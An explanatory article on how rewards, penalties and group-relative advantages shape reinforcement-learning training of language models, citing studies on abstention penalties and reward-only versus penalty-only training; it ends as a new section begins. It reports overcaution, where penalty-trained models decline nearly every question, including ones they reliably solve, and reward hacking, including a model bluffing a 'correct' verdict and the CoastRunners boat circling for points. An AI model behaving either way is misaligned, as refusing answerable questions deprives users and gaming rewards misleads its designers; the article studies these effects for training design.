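# How AI systems respond to penalties and shaped rewards in training

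## How rewards and penalties train an AI system

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the result, and a training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring actions more likely. A positive score is called a reward and a negative score a penalty. Researchers worked out much of the theory on games and robots. In recent years, developers have made reinforcement learning a standard stage in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after a first stage in which the model learns to predict text. Because the terms "reward" and "penalty" come from the study of animals and people, readers may expect, for instance, that a loss weighs more than an equal gain, which may or may not be true of the mathematics used in training.

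### Policy, reward and return

For example, a robot might start on the first square of a four-square corridor, with a charger on the last square. The robot can move left or right, and its *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each move on each square. Before training, the two moves might be equally likely everywhere. Reaching the charger earns a *reward* of 1 and ends the attempt, and every other move earns 0.

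The *return* is the total reward over an attempt. Designers usually discount it, so that a reward arriving n moves after the first is multiplied by γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the direct route of three moves has a return of 0.9² = 0.81. A route that doubles back once takes five moves and has a return of 0.9⁴, about 0.66. Training that raises the expected return will therefore favour the direct route, even though the designers didn't specifically reward going straight.

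Small changes to the rewards can make an unwanted behavior score highest. Suppose the designer adds 0.2 for every move to encourage the robot. The direct route now returns 0.81 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 1.35. A robot that paces up and down forever collects 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2, so the best policy under the new reward never reaches the charger.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) applies the same terms to language models. The situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The action is choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary that often exceeds 50,000 entries, and the policy is the model itself. A complete response corresponds to one trip down the corridor. In much current training on maths and code, the model receives a single score when the response is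 finished, and that score is assigned to every token in it. The return then equals the reward, and no discounting is applied.

### Scoring responses against each other

A score of 0.7 means little on its own. It might be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one, so training methods compare each score with a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, takes the baseline from the model's own other attempts. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, a checker or a second model scores each one, and the procedure computes an *advantage* for each response. In the version that Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use, the advantage is just the distance from the group's average:

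A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

Here r_i is the reward of response i and G is the number of responses in the group. If the model answers a maths problem four times and receives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The update changes the model's weights so that the tokens of the two right answers become more probable in their contexts and the tokens of the two wrong answers become less probable. Training then repeats this process with new prompts, usually for hundreds or thousands of steps.

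The wrong answers in that group earned 0, not a negative number, but the update still pushes them down as hard as it pushes the right ones up. A response becomes less likely when it scores below the others in its group, even if it receives no penalty.

The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is 0.5 here and would turn the four advantages into +1, +1, −1, −1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what this division does when rewards are only 0 or 1. Other things equal, a group with one right answer out of eight gives an update about 44% as strong as an evenly split group's without the division, and about 66% as strong with it. The division therefore shifts weight toward very hard and very easy prompts. It doesn't change the direction of each group's update, and the undivided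 form is easier to reason with.

**Adding a constant changes nothing.** Add 10 to every reward in the group and the mean rises by 10 too, so the advantages stay put. Subtract 1 and the rewards become 0, 0, −1, −1. That looks like a regime of pure punishment, and it produces the same update as 1, 1, 0, 0. The sign of a reward has no meaning of its own in this kind of training; only the differences between responses to the same prompt count. (The robot's extra 0.2 per move did matter, because longer trips collected more of it. The cancellation works only when every response in the group receives the same total.)

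A penalty can change the gaps between rewards. Suppose the four responses are one right answer, one "I don't know" and two wrong answers. If wrong answers earn 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25, and the abstention has an advantage of −0.25, the same as a wrong answer. If wrong answers earn −1, the mean falls to −0.25 and the abstention has an advantage of +0.25. The penalty on errors has made abstaining more likely, even though abstaining still earns 0. How large the penalty must be for abstaining to earn more on average than answering depends on how often the model would have been right.

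**When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the reward produces no update.** If all four answers are wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. Making the penalty a hundred times larger doesn't help, because the mean drops by the same amount. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick give the chance of one as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the prompt and G is the group size. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, the chance is about 66% in a group of eight. Over 215,608 maths problems with known solve rates, they put it at 44% for groups of eight.

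He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found the same problem in live training runs with models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They report that 28–45% of training batches gave no usable signal, though their metric counts individual groups. Across 245 runs, the early rate of such groups accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Part of that link probably reflects difficulty, which the team varied deliberately and which would affect both numbers. Their remedy adds made-up scores to the average, so that eight wrong answers fall below the baseline and the update makes all of them less likely. The team reports accuracy gains of 4–6 percentage points.

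Many training set-ups include an extra term that pulls the model back toward an earlier copy of itself. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that this pull continues when every advantage is zero, so the weights may still move even though the reward contributes nothing to the update.

**A penalty acts only on behaviour the model sampled.** The update has one term for each response the model wrote. If a model invents a citation once in a thousand responses, a group of 16 responses has about a 1.6% chance of including one with an invented citation. In the other groups, the penalty has no effect, whatever its size.

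When the penalty does apply, the probability it removes from one response shifts to the alternatives. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) traced how this happens in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. Suppose three candidates for the next token have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the model picks the first in a response that turns out to be wrong. The update lowers that token's score and raises the other two in the ratio 3 to 1, matching their existing probabilities. A penalty thus carries no information about what the model should have written. Zhu and colleagues consider this a strength because their models got better at maths this way, but the benefit depends on the quality of the alternatives, since the penalty will reinforce another bad habit if that is the second most likely response.

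Updates on one prompt also affect behaviour on others. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) model this effect as proportional to the overlap between the two prompts' gradients, the directions in which each would move the weights. A behaviour that was never sampled on one prompt can therefore become rarer or more common because of updates on a similar prompt.

### Where the scores come from

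A *verifiable reward* comes from a check that a program can run. A response gets 1 if its final answer matches the known one or its code passes its unit tests (small automatic checks that a function returns the right output), and 0 otherwise. Some developers use +1 and −1 instead, which just doubles every advantage in the formula without division.

No such check exists for a short story or a counselling session. There, developers typically collect pairs of responses, ask people which one they prefer, and train a second model to predict the choices. This *preference reward model* gives each response a score, and the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

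P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second))

If the first response scores 2 points higher than the second, the formula gives an 88% chance that a person would prefer it. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the scores for a given prompt have no natural zero. This doesn't matter for a training method that subtracts the group mean. The scores are also finely graded, so exact ties are rare and nearly every group produces some update. But if four stories are about equally good, the small differences between their scores may be noise, in which case the update is based on noise.

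Both kinds of score stand in for something the designer cares about more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives everyday examples: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests for working code. The measured quantity is called the *proxy reward*. Zhu and colleagues credit verifiable rewards with reducing the problems that proxies cause, and a check against a known numerical answer is certainly harder to exploit than a model of human taste. But verifiable rewards protect only against errors that the check can detect. Bottman and Oblomkov point out that in code review, a test can prove that a program has a bug, but no finite set of tests can prove that it has none. A reviewer trained with test-based rewards is therefore rewarded for calling a faulty program "correct" whenever the tests miss the fault.

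*Reward hacking* means earning a high proxy reward without doing what the designer intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it slightly more narrowly, requiring that the behaviour degrade or bypass the intended goal. The classic example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. The trained program instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

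This is the same problem as in the pacing robot example, except that nobody planted the flaw on purpose. The circling scored well, so training made it more likely. The definition doesn't require the program to understand the designer's aim, let alone defy it. Human institutions do something similar. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective. Preference reward models are vulnerable too. Baldo and colleagues trained a story-writing model on one, and almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

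### Trained penalties and stated penalties

People use "penalty" for two different things with language models. A *trained penalty* is a negative term in the reward. It changes the advantages, which change the weights, so the model behaves differently afterwards even if no prompt mentions a penalty. A *stated penalty* is a sentence in the prompt, such as "you lose five points for a wrong answer". It doesn't change the weights. In the corridor example, this is like moving the robot to a different square without changing its policy. A stated penalty therefore has an effect only if earlier training gave the model a tendency to respond to such sentences.

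In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 leading models that they could abstain and that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. But when the researchers built a penalty into the training of a 4-billion-parameter model, raising it from 0 to 10 increased abstentions on difficult maths problems from near zero to 34% and cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%.

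The contrast isn't clean, because those are different models answering different questions. The same maths experiment offers a closer comparison. The researchers trained one more model with a penalty that varied at random, and stated the current value in each prompt. Even after this training, the model's abstention rate moved by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest stated penalties, compared with 34 points between the models that had each trained under one fixed penalty.

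A rise in abstention after a prompt change is also weak evidence that the stated number caused the rise. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that the wording of the offer to abstain mattered far more than the scoring rule.

### Weak, conflicting and complex incentives

An incentive is *weak* when the reward for the wanted behaviour is only slightly higher than for the alternative (or slightly lower), or when the difference rarely shows up within a group. Bottman and Oblomkov found that nearly equal rewards did not produce a near-tie in behaviour. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. The model could claim without proof that the conclusion followed and receive a guaranteed reward. Or it could answer that the conclusion did not follow and list everything that did, which earned a larger reward, but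 only if a checker accepted the list. When the conclusion did not follow, the first answer was a bluff. The researchers set the expected reward for the honest answer 5% below that for the bluff.

In four runs with the checker, honesty dipped and then recovered, and the model ended up giving the honest verdict on 68–85% of those puzzles. In four more runs, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random, at the same average rate as the checker had at the start. Honesty collapsed in all four. The checker gave better lists more reward, so the honest answer could overtake the bluff before dying out, but the lottery didn't reward improvement. When incentives are weak, comparing expected rewards before training isn't enough to predict the outcome.

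Incentives *conflict* when they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. Two terms in one reward can conflict, such as one for thoroughness and one for brevity, and so can two sets of prompts. Bottman and Oblomkov trained two code-reviewing models and set the expected reward for proving a bug at three times the guaranteed reward for the verdict "correct". The incentive worked as intended on faulty programs, but it also pushed the models to report bugs in programs that had none, and they recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct.

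*Complex* incentives combine so many terms, steps or checks that a designer cannot tell by inspection which response scores highest. The corridor has only one reward and still went wrong with a single careless addition. Baldo and colleagues, by contrast, start from a preference model's score, which no one can write out as a rule, and subtract 0.5 for each item on a list of bad habits that changes during training. To find out what such a reward favours, a designer has to train on it, or at least score a large sample of responses and examine the highest-scoring ones.

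## Choosing whether to reward success or penalise failure

A designer who wants a robot to reach a charger can reward it for arriving or penalise it for every move along the way. For a language model that writes one response and gets one score, rewards and penalties can have the same effect, because a constant added to every score in a group cancels out. They differ sharply when the system can control how long an attempt lasts.

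### When the system can end the attempt

Suppose each step costs 1 and a goal ten steps away pays 5. The robot can also crash at the first step, which costs 3 more and ends the attempt, or *episode*. Without discounting, the two returns are:

Reaching the goal: 10 × (−1) + 5 = −5

Crashing at once: −1 − 3 = −4

Crashing is optimal because it returns −4, while reaching the goal returns −5. The robot incurs the crash penalty but avoids nine more steps at a penalty of 1 each. Adding 1 to the reward for every step reverses the order, because the robot receives the extra 1 ten times on the way to the goal but only once if it crashes. Reaching the goal then returns 5 and crashing returns −3, although the goal reward and crash penalty are unchanged. Any addition above 1/9 per step would have made reaching the goal optimal.

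The designer could instead raise the crash penalty. In this example, any penalty above 4 makes reaching the goal the better option. But a goal twenty steps away would need a penalty above 14, so a penalty that works on short routes can fail on long ones.

The opposite case is a reward of 1 for every step. The ten-step route then returns 15, while a robot that wanders until a 100-step time limit collects 100. Positive step rewards favour delay, as happened with the pacing robot in the corridor. The CoastRunners boat is a documented case, although its reward was for targets instead of steps.

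Researchers have documented both faults in imitation learning, where a program learns its reward from an expert's demonstrations. Many implementations wrongly gave the state after the end of an episode a value of 0. If the learned rewards are all negative, the program quits early because 0 is better than continuing, and if they are all positive, it stalls to keep collecting them. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls these faults termination bias and survival bias.

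*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, includes one task that rewards every step and another that penalises every step. In both, the program can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or enter a third state that ends the episode. With a reward of 1 per step, it should keep moving; with a penalty of 1 per step, it should end the episode. An algorithm that has mistakenly learned a negative reward for every state does well on the penalty task and badly on the reward task, so a designer who ran only the penalty task would wrongly conclude that the algorithm worked.

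*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) removes the incentive to quit early by learning a reward for the ended state too, and counting it as if the episode continued. With a discount of 0.9, a penalty of 1 per step forever adds up to −10. If the ended state also carries a penalty of 1 per step, quitting also totals −10, so the agent gains nothing by it. A constant added to every step, including those after the end, then changes every route's total by the same amount and doesn't affect which route is best.

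Single-response training avoids the problem because each response gets one score, however long it is. A penalty per token or per tool call brings the problem back, because shorter attempts incur it fewer times. A language-model agent that is penalised for each tool call and can give up at any time can reduce its total penalty by quitting early, much as the robot could by crashing.

### Learning only from right answers, or only from wrong ones

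When each response gets a single score, choosing between reward and penalty means choosing which responses the model learns from. Zhu and colleagues scored right answers +1 and wrong answers −1, so the training objective splits into a sum over right answers and a sum over wrong ones. They trained separate models on each sum. Reward-only training, which they call positive sample reinforcement, makes right answers more likely, while penalty-only training, or negative sample reinforcement, makes wrong answers less likely. They had to switch off the usual normalisation for these runs because, with it, identical scores would have produced no update.

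The researchers' main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which specialises in maths. They trained it on 7,500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight responses to each. They tested it on other MATH problems and on two American competitions, AIME 2025 and AMC23, drawing 256 responses per problem. The usual measure is Pass@1, the accuracy at one attempt. Pass@256 is the share of problems the model gets right at least once in 256 attempts, so it measures whether the model can find an answer at all.

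| Training (% of problems solved) | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Reward-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Penalty-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
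| Both, rewards × 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

(PPO is an older method that takes its baseline from a second trained model.)

Penalty-only training never directly reinforced a right answer, but it raised one-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, to within a point of the standard methods. Reward-only training did almost as well with one attempt but fell behind when the model was allowed more. By four attempts, it scored 81.6% on MATH, below the untrained model's 83.7%.

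AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between 53.3% and 50.0% is a single problem. The GRPO and PPO runs also included a small term that encouraged the model to stay close to the original, and the two split runs didn't, so the comparison between them isn't perfectly controlled.

Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode, which is meant for long reasoning, turned off. In thinking mode, the model solves 94.5% of MATH problems in one attempt. Penalty-only training raised the non-thinking score to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, while reward-only training didn't improve it. They attribute this to rewards strengthening whatever the model currently does most, which here was answering without the better reasoning it was capable of.

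### Why penalties preserve diversity

Take again the three candidate tokens with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and suppose the model picks the first. In the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, each token has a raw score (a logit) that determines its probability. A reward raises the picked token's score in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is its probability, and lowers each other token's score in proportion to p times that token's own probability. A penalty does the reverse. The changes here are 0.24 for the first token, 0.18 for the second and 0.06 for the third. With a step size of 1, the probabilities become:

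| | First (picked) | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| After a reward | 68.9% | 22.6% | 8.5% |
| After a penalty | 50.4% | 38.3% | 11.3% |

Rewarding the most likely token lowers the probability of every alternative, including any that would also have led to a right answer. The model then picks that token more often and is rewarded for it more often. Penalising the token shifts probability back to the alternatives, mainly the second most likely one.

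Researchers measure this spread of probability across tokens as *entropy*, which is high when many tokens are plausible and near zero when one token has almost all the probability. In the Zhu experiments, reward-only training cut entropy quickly, penalty-only training kept it close to the base model's, and GRPO and PPO fell in between. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) likewise traces the loss of entropy mainly to tokens with positive advantages. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the result as a feedback loop in which a model with lower entropy explores less, finds fewer new successes, and so reinforces an even narrower set of behaviours.

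Whether a penalty raises or lowers diversity depends on which token the model picked. If the model is penalised for picking the third token, most of the lost probability goes to the likeliest token, which rises to about 61.4%. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in real training runs, where heavier penalties on improbable tokens lowered entropy and heavier rewards for them raised it. Penalties still increase diversity overall, probably because a model samples its likeliest tokens most often.

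Zhu and colleagues say penalties protect the model in two further ways. First, a penalty barely changes a token with a probability of 99%, because the update is scaled by p(1 − p), which is then only 0.0099. Basic grammar therefore survives even when it appears in wrong answers. Reward updates contain the same factor, so they offer this protection too. Second, penalty updates stop once the model stops making mistakes, whereas raw rewards go on strengthening answers to problems the model always solves. GRPO also stops updating on those problems, because a group of answers that are all correct produces no update.

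Penalties also have a drawback that doesn't appear in the three-token example. A wrong solution can share many valid steps with right ones, and penalising the whole response penalises those steps too. *ResRL* (2026) identifies this as a side effect of heavier penalties, and proposes suppressing only the part of a wrong answer's internal representation that right answers don't share.

### Does the result hold for other models?

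The effects on diversity have replicated well. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison on three models and found the same pattern in entropy, with shorter responses from reward-only training and longer ones from penalty-only training. *EAPO* (2026) reports the same for open-ended question answering, where no single answer is correct.

The claim that penalties alone are enough has held up less well. Tang and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with only rewards or only penalties improved the training reward, but using both worked better, and penalty-only training only matched the standard method at 32 attempts. On a model that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, using either alone made the model worse. Both also failed on Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model without specialised maths training. Reward-only training taught the model to skip its reasoning and guess the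 answer, while penalty-only training kept moving probability away from likely tokens until the model sometimes wrote garbled text.

Reward-only training is also fragile in small models. In *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026), the reward and response length of a 0.5-billion-parameter model collapsed within the first 20 steps. The reward-only models also gave answers without reasoning on an arithmetic puzzle, much like the guessing that Tang and colleagues observed. Training on raw rewards without a baseline collapsed even at 1.5 billion parameters.

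Penalty-only training tends to fail later. Zhu and colleagues report a noticeable decline after hundreds of steps, which their weighted mixture of rewards and penalties avoided. Developers usually generate responses with one piece of software and update the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Tang and colleagues found that learning from penalties widened this gap, and that giving penalties more weight widened it further, which may be another source of instability.

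Both teams recommended combining rewards and penalties, with more weight on penalties. Zhu and colleagues multiplied rewards by 0.1, while Tang and colleagues got their best validation results with rewards at half the weight of penalties. Tang and colleagues also found that the ratio mattered much more than the absolute sizes. The gain from favouring penalties is modest. When Tang and colleagues tested the Zhu mixture on five benchmarks, it averaged about one point more than DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, on each of the three models.

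### Problems the model almost never solves

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, suspected that penalties work only when the model already has some ability at the task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths, where it was fairly strong, and on SynLogic's logic puzzles, where it was very weak. On a 500-problem maths test, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 68.7% with penalties only, 70.3% with rewards only and 71.0% with both. On the puzzles, accuracy stayed at 1.5% with penalties only, but rose to 24.8% with rewards only and 42.6% with both.

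Llama-3.1-8B showed the same split on the puzzles, scoring 0.0% with penalties and 13.0% with rewards. The rule isn't exact, because penalties did slightly better than rewards on the 500-problem maths test (36.9% against 35.7%), even though Wu and colleagues also class Llama as weak at maths.

This mechanism may explain why the puzzles were hard to learn from penalties. A penalty rules out one wrong answer among a vast number, so it barely raises the probability of a rare right answer. A reward can strengthen that right answer directly the first time the model finds it. Entropy stayed high in the penalty-only puzzle runs, so the model kept exploring, but it didn't improve.

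Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, add that a penalty can make a rare correct answer rarer by strengthening a wrong answer that was already more likely. After about 300 training steps, their GRPO-trained models, which learn from both rewards and penalties, solved fewer problems than the base models when given 256 attempts at each. They remedied this by training only on problems where the model's most likely response fails, with a pull toward its original behaviour.

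Neither rewards nor penalties can reinforce an answer that never comes up. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) proves that, in its model of training, a type of answer that starts with zero probability stays at zero. Tang and colleagues report that penalties lead to more "discovery", but they measure it as the share of word sequences that haven't appeared before, so garbled text would also score well.

When every sampled answer to a problem is wrong, ordinary GRPO makes no update, and researchers disagree about whether to penalise those answers instead. *Know What You Know* (2026) gives every response in such a group an advantage of −1, then adjusts it for the model's uncertainty. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) noticed that wrong answers to problems the model was about to solve had more uncertainty near the beginning. They gave those answers larger penalties and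 report that scores at 256 attempts rose by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025, which is about three and two more problems, respectively, on each 30-problem test.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, instead skip groups in which every response fails, on the grounds that these groups don't show which responses should become more likely. Their method multiplies each penalty by the share of the group that passed the check, so penalties are zero when no responses pass and a quarter of full strength when two in eight do. The penalty on a response also weakens once the model is less likely to produce it than it was originally.

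Xu and colleagues designed a penalty-only method for checks that can prove failure but can't prove success. On one set of coding problems, about 21% of the programs that passed the public tests were still wrong, and on another about 65%. Rewarding every pass would reinforce many faulty programs, whereas a failed test is reliable evidence of a bug. Across five code, logic and maths benchmarks, the method averaged 52.9% at 16 attempts with a 4-billion-parameter model, against 48.9% for GRPO and 46.9% for the base model. Its gain over GRPO was about the same with an 8-billion-parameter model.

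### What speaks for each choice

If the system can end its own episodes, the designer should calculate the return for finishing, quitting at once and stalling until the time limit before choosing between step penalties and step rewards. The calculation should cover both the longest and shortest routes to finishing. Step penalties are reasonable if finishing still returns more than quitting, and step rewards are reasonable if finishing returns more than stalling.

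For single responses, the case for rewards is strongest when success is rare or the task is unfamiliar, because a reward identifies a particular right answer, which a penalty doesn't. Rewards also make the model's answers less diverse, but this matters little to a developer who cares only about the first attempt, at least until the model starts guessing.

Penalties help more when the model is already fairly capable and users can sample many attempts and check them. They are also safer than rewards when passing the check is weak evidence that an answer is right. Training on penalties alone for hundreds of steps is risky, and in most of these experiments, training on both signals worked as well or better. For a capable model with a reliable check, the evidence favours using both and giving rewards less weight than penalties. In the two studies with this weighting, rewards had between a tenth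 and a half of the penalties' weight.

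## Setting the size of a training penalty

A designer who penalises errors must also choose the size of the penalty. If the model may decline to answer, that size determines how likely the model must be to be right before answering is better than declining. If the penalty targets cheating, its size can determine whether training makes the cheating less frequent or only slows its growth.

### The answer threshold

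Suppose a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = (1 + k)p − k

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when this is positive:

p > k / (1 + k)

The right-hand side is the *answer threshold*, t.

| Penalty k | Answer threshold t | Average reward for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
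|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.6 |
| 5 | 0.83 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −1.2 |
| 20 | 0.95 | −3.2 |

The threshold rises quickly at first and then flattens, so doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 raises it by only about four percentage points. A designer who knows the threshold t can calculate the penalty k as k = t / (1 − t), so a threshold of 99% needs a penalty of 99.

The same rule can appear on other scales. Moon gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention. Subtracting t from all three and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a right answer, −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, which is the original scheme. Another version fixes the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varies the reward for abstaining, a. Mohamadi and colleagues show that its threshold is (1 + a)/2, so a reward of 0.3 for abstaining is equivalent to setting k at about 1.9.

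Within a group of responses, abstaining has a positive advantage when k is larger than the ratio of right to wrong answers. With one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, any k above 0.5 makes abstaining more likely.

This arithmetic assumes that the training method doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, in a group of eight with seven abstentions and one attempt, the attempt has an advantage of 7/8 if right and −7k/8 if wrong, so a wrong attempt counts k times as much. With the division, the advantages become +2.65 and −2.65 for every value of k. A model that mostly abstains would then learn to answer whenever it was right more than half the time, even with k at 20. Mohamadi and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, a version without the division.

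The arithmetic also assumes a reliable checker. If the checker randomly rejects more than 1/(1 + k) of right answers, even an answer that is certain to be right loses reward on average, and the best policy is to always abstain. That limit is 9% for a penalty of 10 and 5% for a penalty of 20. In the maths experiment below, 10% to 21% of the apparent errors differed from the correct answer only in notation, such as a different typesetting command for the same fraction. These made up only about 1% of all responses, too few to matter much at the penalties used.

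### Training with a fixed penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues first tested the rule on Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle in which every inhabitant of an island either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver uses their statements to work out who is who. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 80,000 puzzles, two-thirds of them easy and one-third hard, and repeated the training with k set to 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20.

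With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 and 5, the reported error rate fell below 2%. These models declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones, so they had learned to distinguish them. Accuracy on the puzzles a model chose to answer rose from 84% with no penalty to 95% with a penalty of 1 and over 99% with a penalty of 10.

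The exact error rates are less certain than the direction of the effect. At k = 1, the model solved 77.5% of puzzles and declined 19.5%, which leaves 3% unaccounted for. An appendix caption gives an error rate of 10–15% for the largest penalties.

**A penalty of 10 nearly stopped the model from answering.** Around step 80 of training, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300 it declined only 10% of them, but still more than 95% of the hard ones. The model could recover because it still attempted a few easy puzzles. If it abstains 97% of the time, about 22% of groups of eight responses contain at least one attempt, and a correct attempt scores higher than the abstentions in its group.

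At k = 20, the model learned to decline every puzzle. The threshold alone doesn't explain this, because the model trained at k = 10 would have averaged 0.559 per puzzle with a penalty of 20 per error, while always declining earns 0. A model this size can therefore carry out a much better policy, but training at k = 20 didn't produce it.

The early stages of training probably explain the failure. The researchers cut responses off at 4,096 tokens, and at the start about 90% of responses to hard puzzles and 25% of responses to easy ones hit that limit. The penalty for a response without a readable answer was 1.5 times the penalty for a wrong one, or 30 points at k = 20. "I don't know" carried no penalty, so it was the easiest way for the model to avoid large penalties before it had learned to solve puzzles within the limit. Once all eight responses in a group abstain, the reward produces no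 further update. Moon cites other work in which reinforcement learning collapsed into constant abstention.

For the maths experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model and the two hardest levels of the MATH collection. They began with 20 steps that penalised badly formatted responses but not wrong answers, then trained one model per penalty. These are the results on 2,538 other problems, with 16 responses to each:

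| Penalty k | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

The first unit of penalty did most of the useful work. Going from 0 to 1 removed 5.2 percentage points of errors at a cost of 0.9 points of right answers. Going from 5 to 10 removed another 2.5 points of errors but cost 19 points of right answers. That is still a good trade if an error really costs ten times what a right answer is worth, and a poor one if it costs twice as much. (The researchers picked the best checkpoint of each run on these same problems, which may flatter the figures slightly.)

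**The penalty sets a threshold for answering, and the abstention rate depends on how many questions the model can answer correctly.** The researchers also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice medical questions, of which it got only about half right without a penalty. With a penalty of 1, it declined 46% of them, compared with 6% in the maths experiment. With a penalty of 5, it declined 93% and got 87% of the rest right. With a penalty of 10, it declined 99.6%.

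The two collapses look alike but have different causes. With a penalty of 10 per error on the medical questions, the model trained at k = 5 would have averaged about −0.03 per question, slightly worse than never answering. Abstaining on nearly every question was therefore about the best this model could do, and improving on that would take a model with more medical knowledge. On the puzzles, a smaller training penalty would have been enough to prevent the collapse.

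Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether the models decline the right questions by checking how the unpenalised model did on the problems each model usually declined. In maths, the k = 1 model declined 154 problems, and the unpenalised model was right on only 33.6% of those, against 88.5% overall. The k = 10 model declined 878, of which the unpenalised model got 75.2% right. Declining them gives up many right answers, but 75.2% is well below the 91% threshold for answering. Individual cases do show excess caution. The k = 10 model declined one logic puzzle on 72% of attempts, though it never got it wrong and the unpenalised model solved it every time.

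Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, and a designer may not know in advance how heavily to penalise errors. The designer can instead train one model to state its probability of being right, then discard answers below a chosen threshold. In the maths experiment, this did about as well as penalty training when errors carried no penalty. With a penalty of 10, it gave a similar share of wrong answers (2.6%, against 2.8% with penalty training) but far fewer right ones (42.7% against 62.9%), because many correct answers were discarded for having a stated confidence below 91%.

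Another option is to ask the most cautious model first, then give a less cautious model the problems it declines. Going from k = 10 down to k = 1 gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong. The k = 1 model alone gave 87.6% right and 6.3% wrong, so the sequence added little on these problems.

### When a penalty is too small to reverse learning

In the abstention experiments, even the smallest penalty reduced errors. But a penalty on a particular way of earning reward can fail completely, because the penalised response may still score above the rest of its group.

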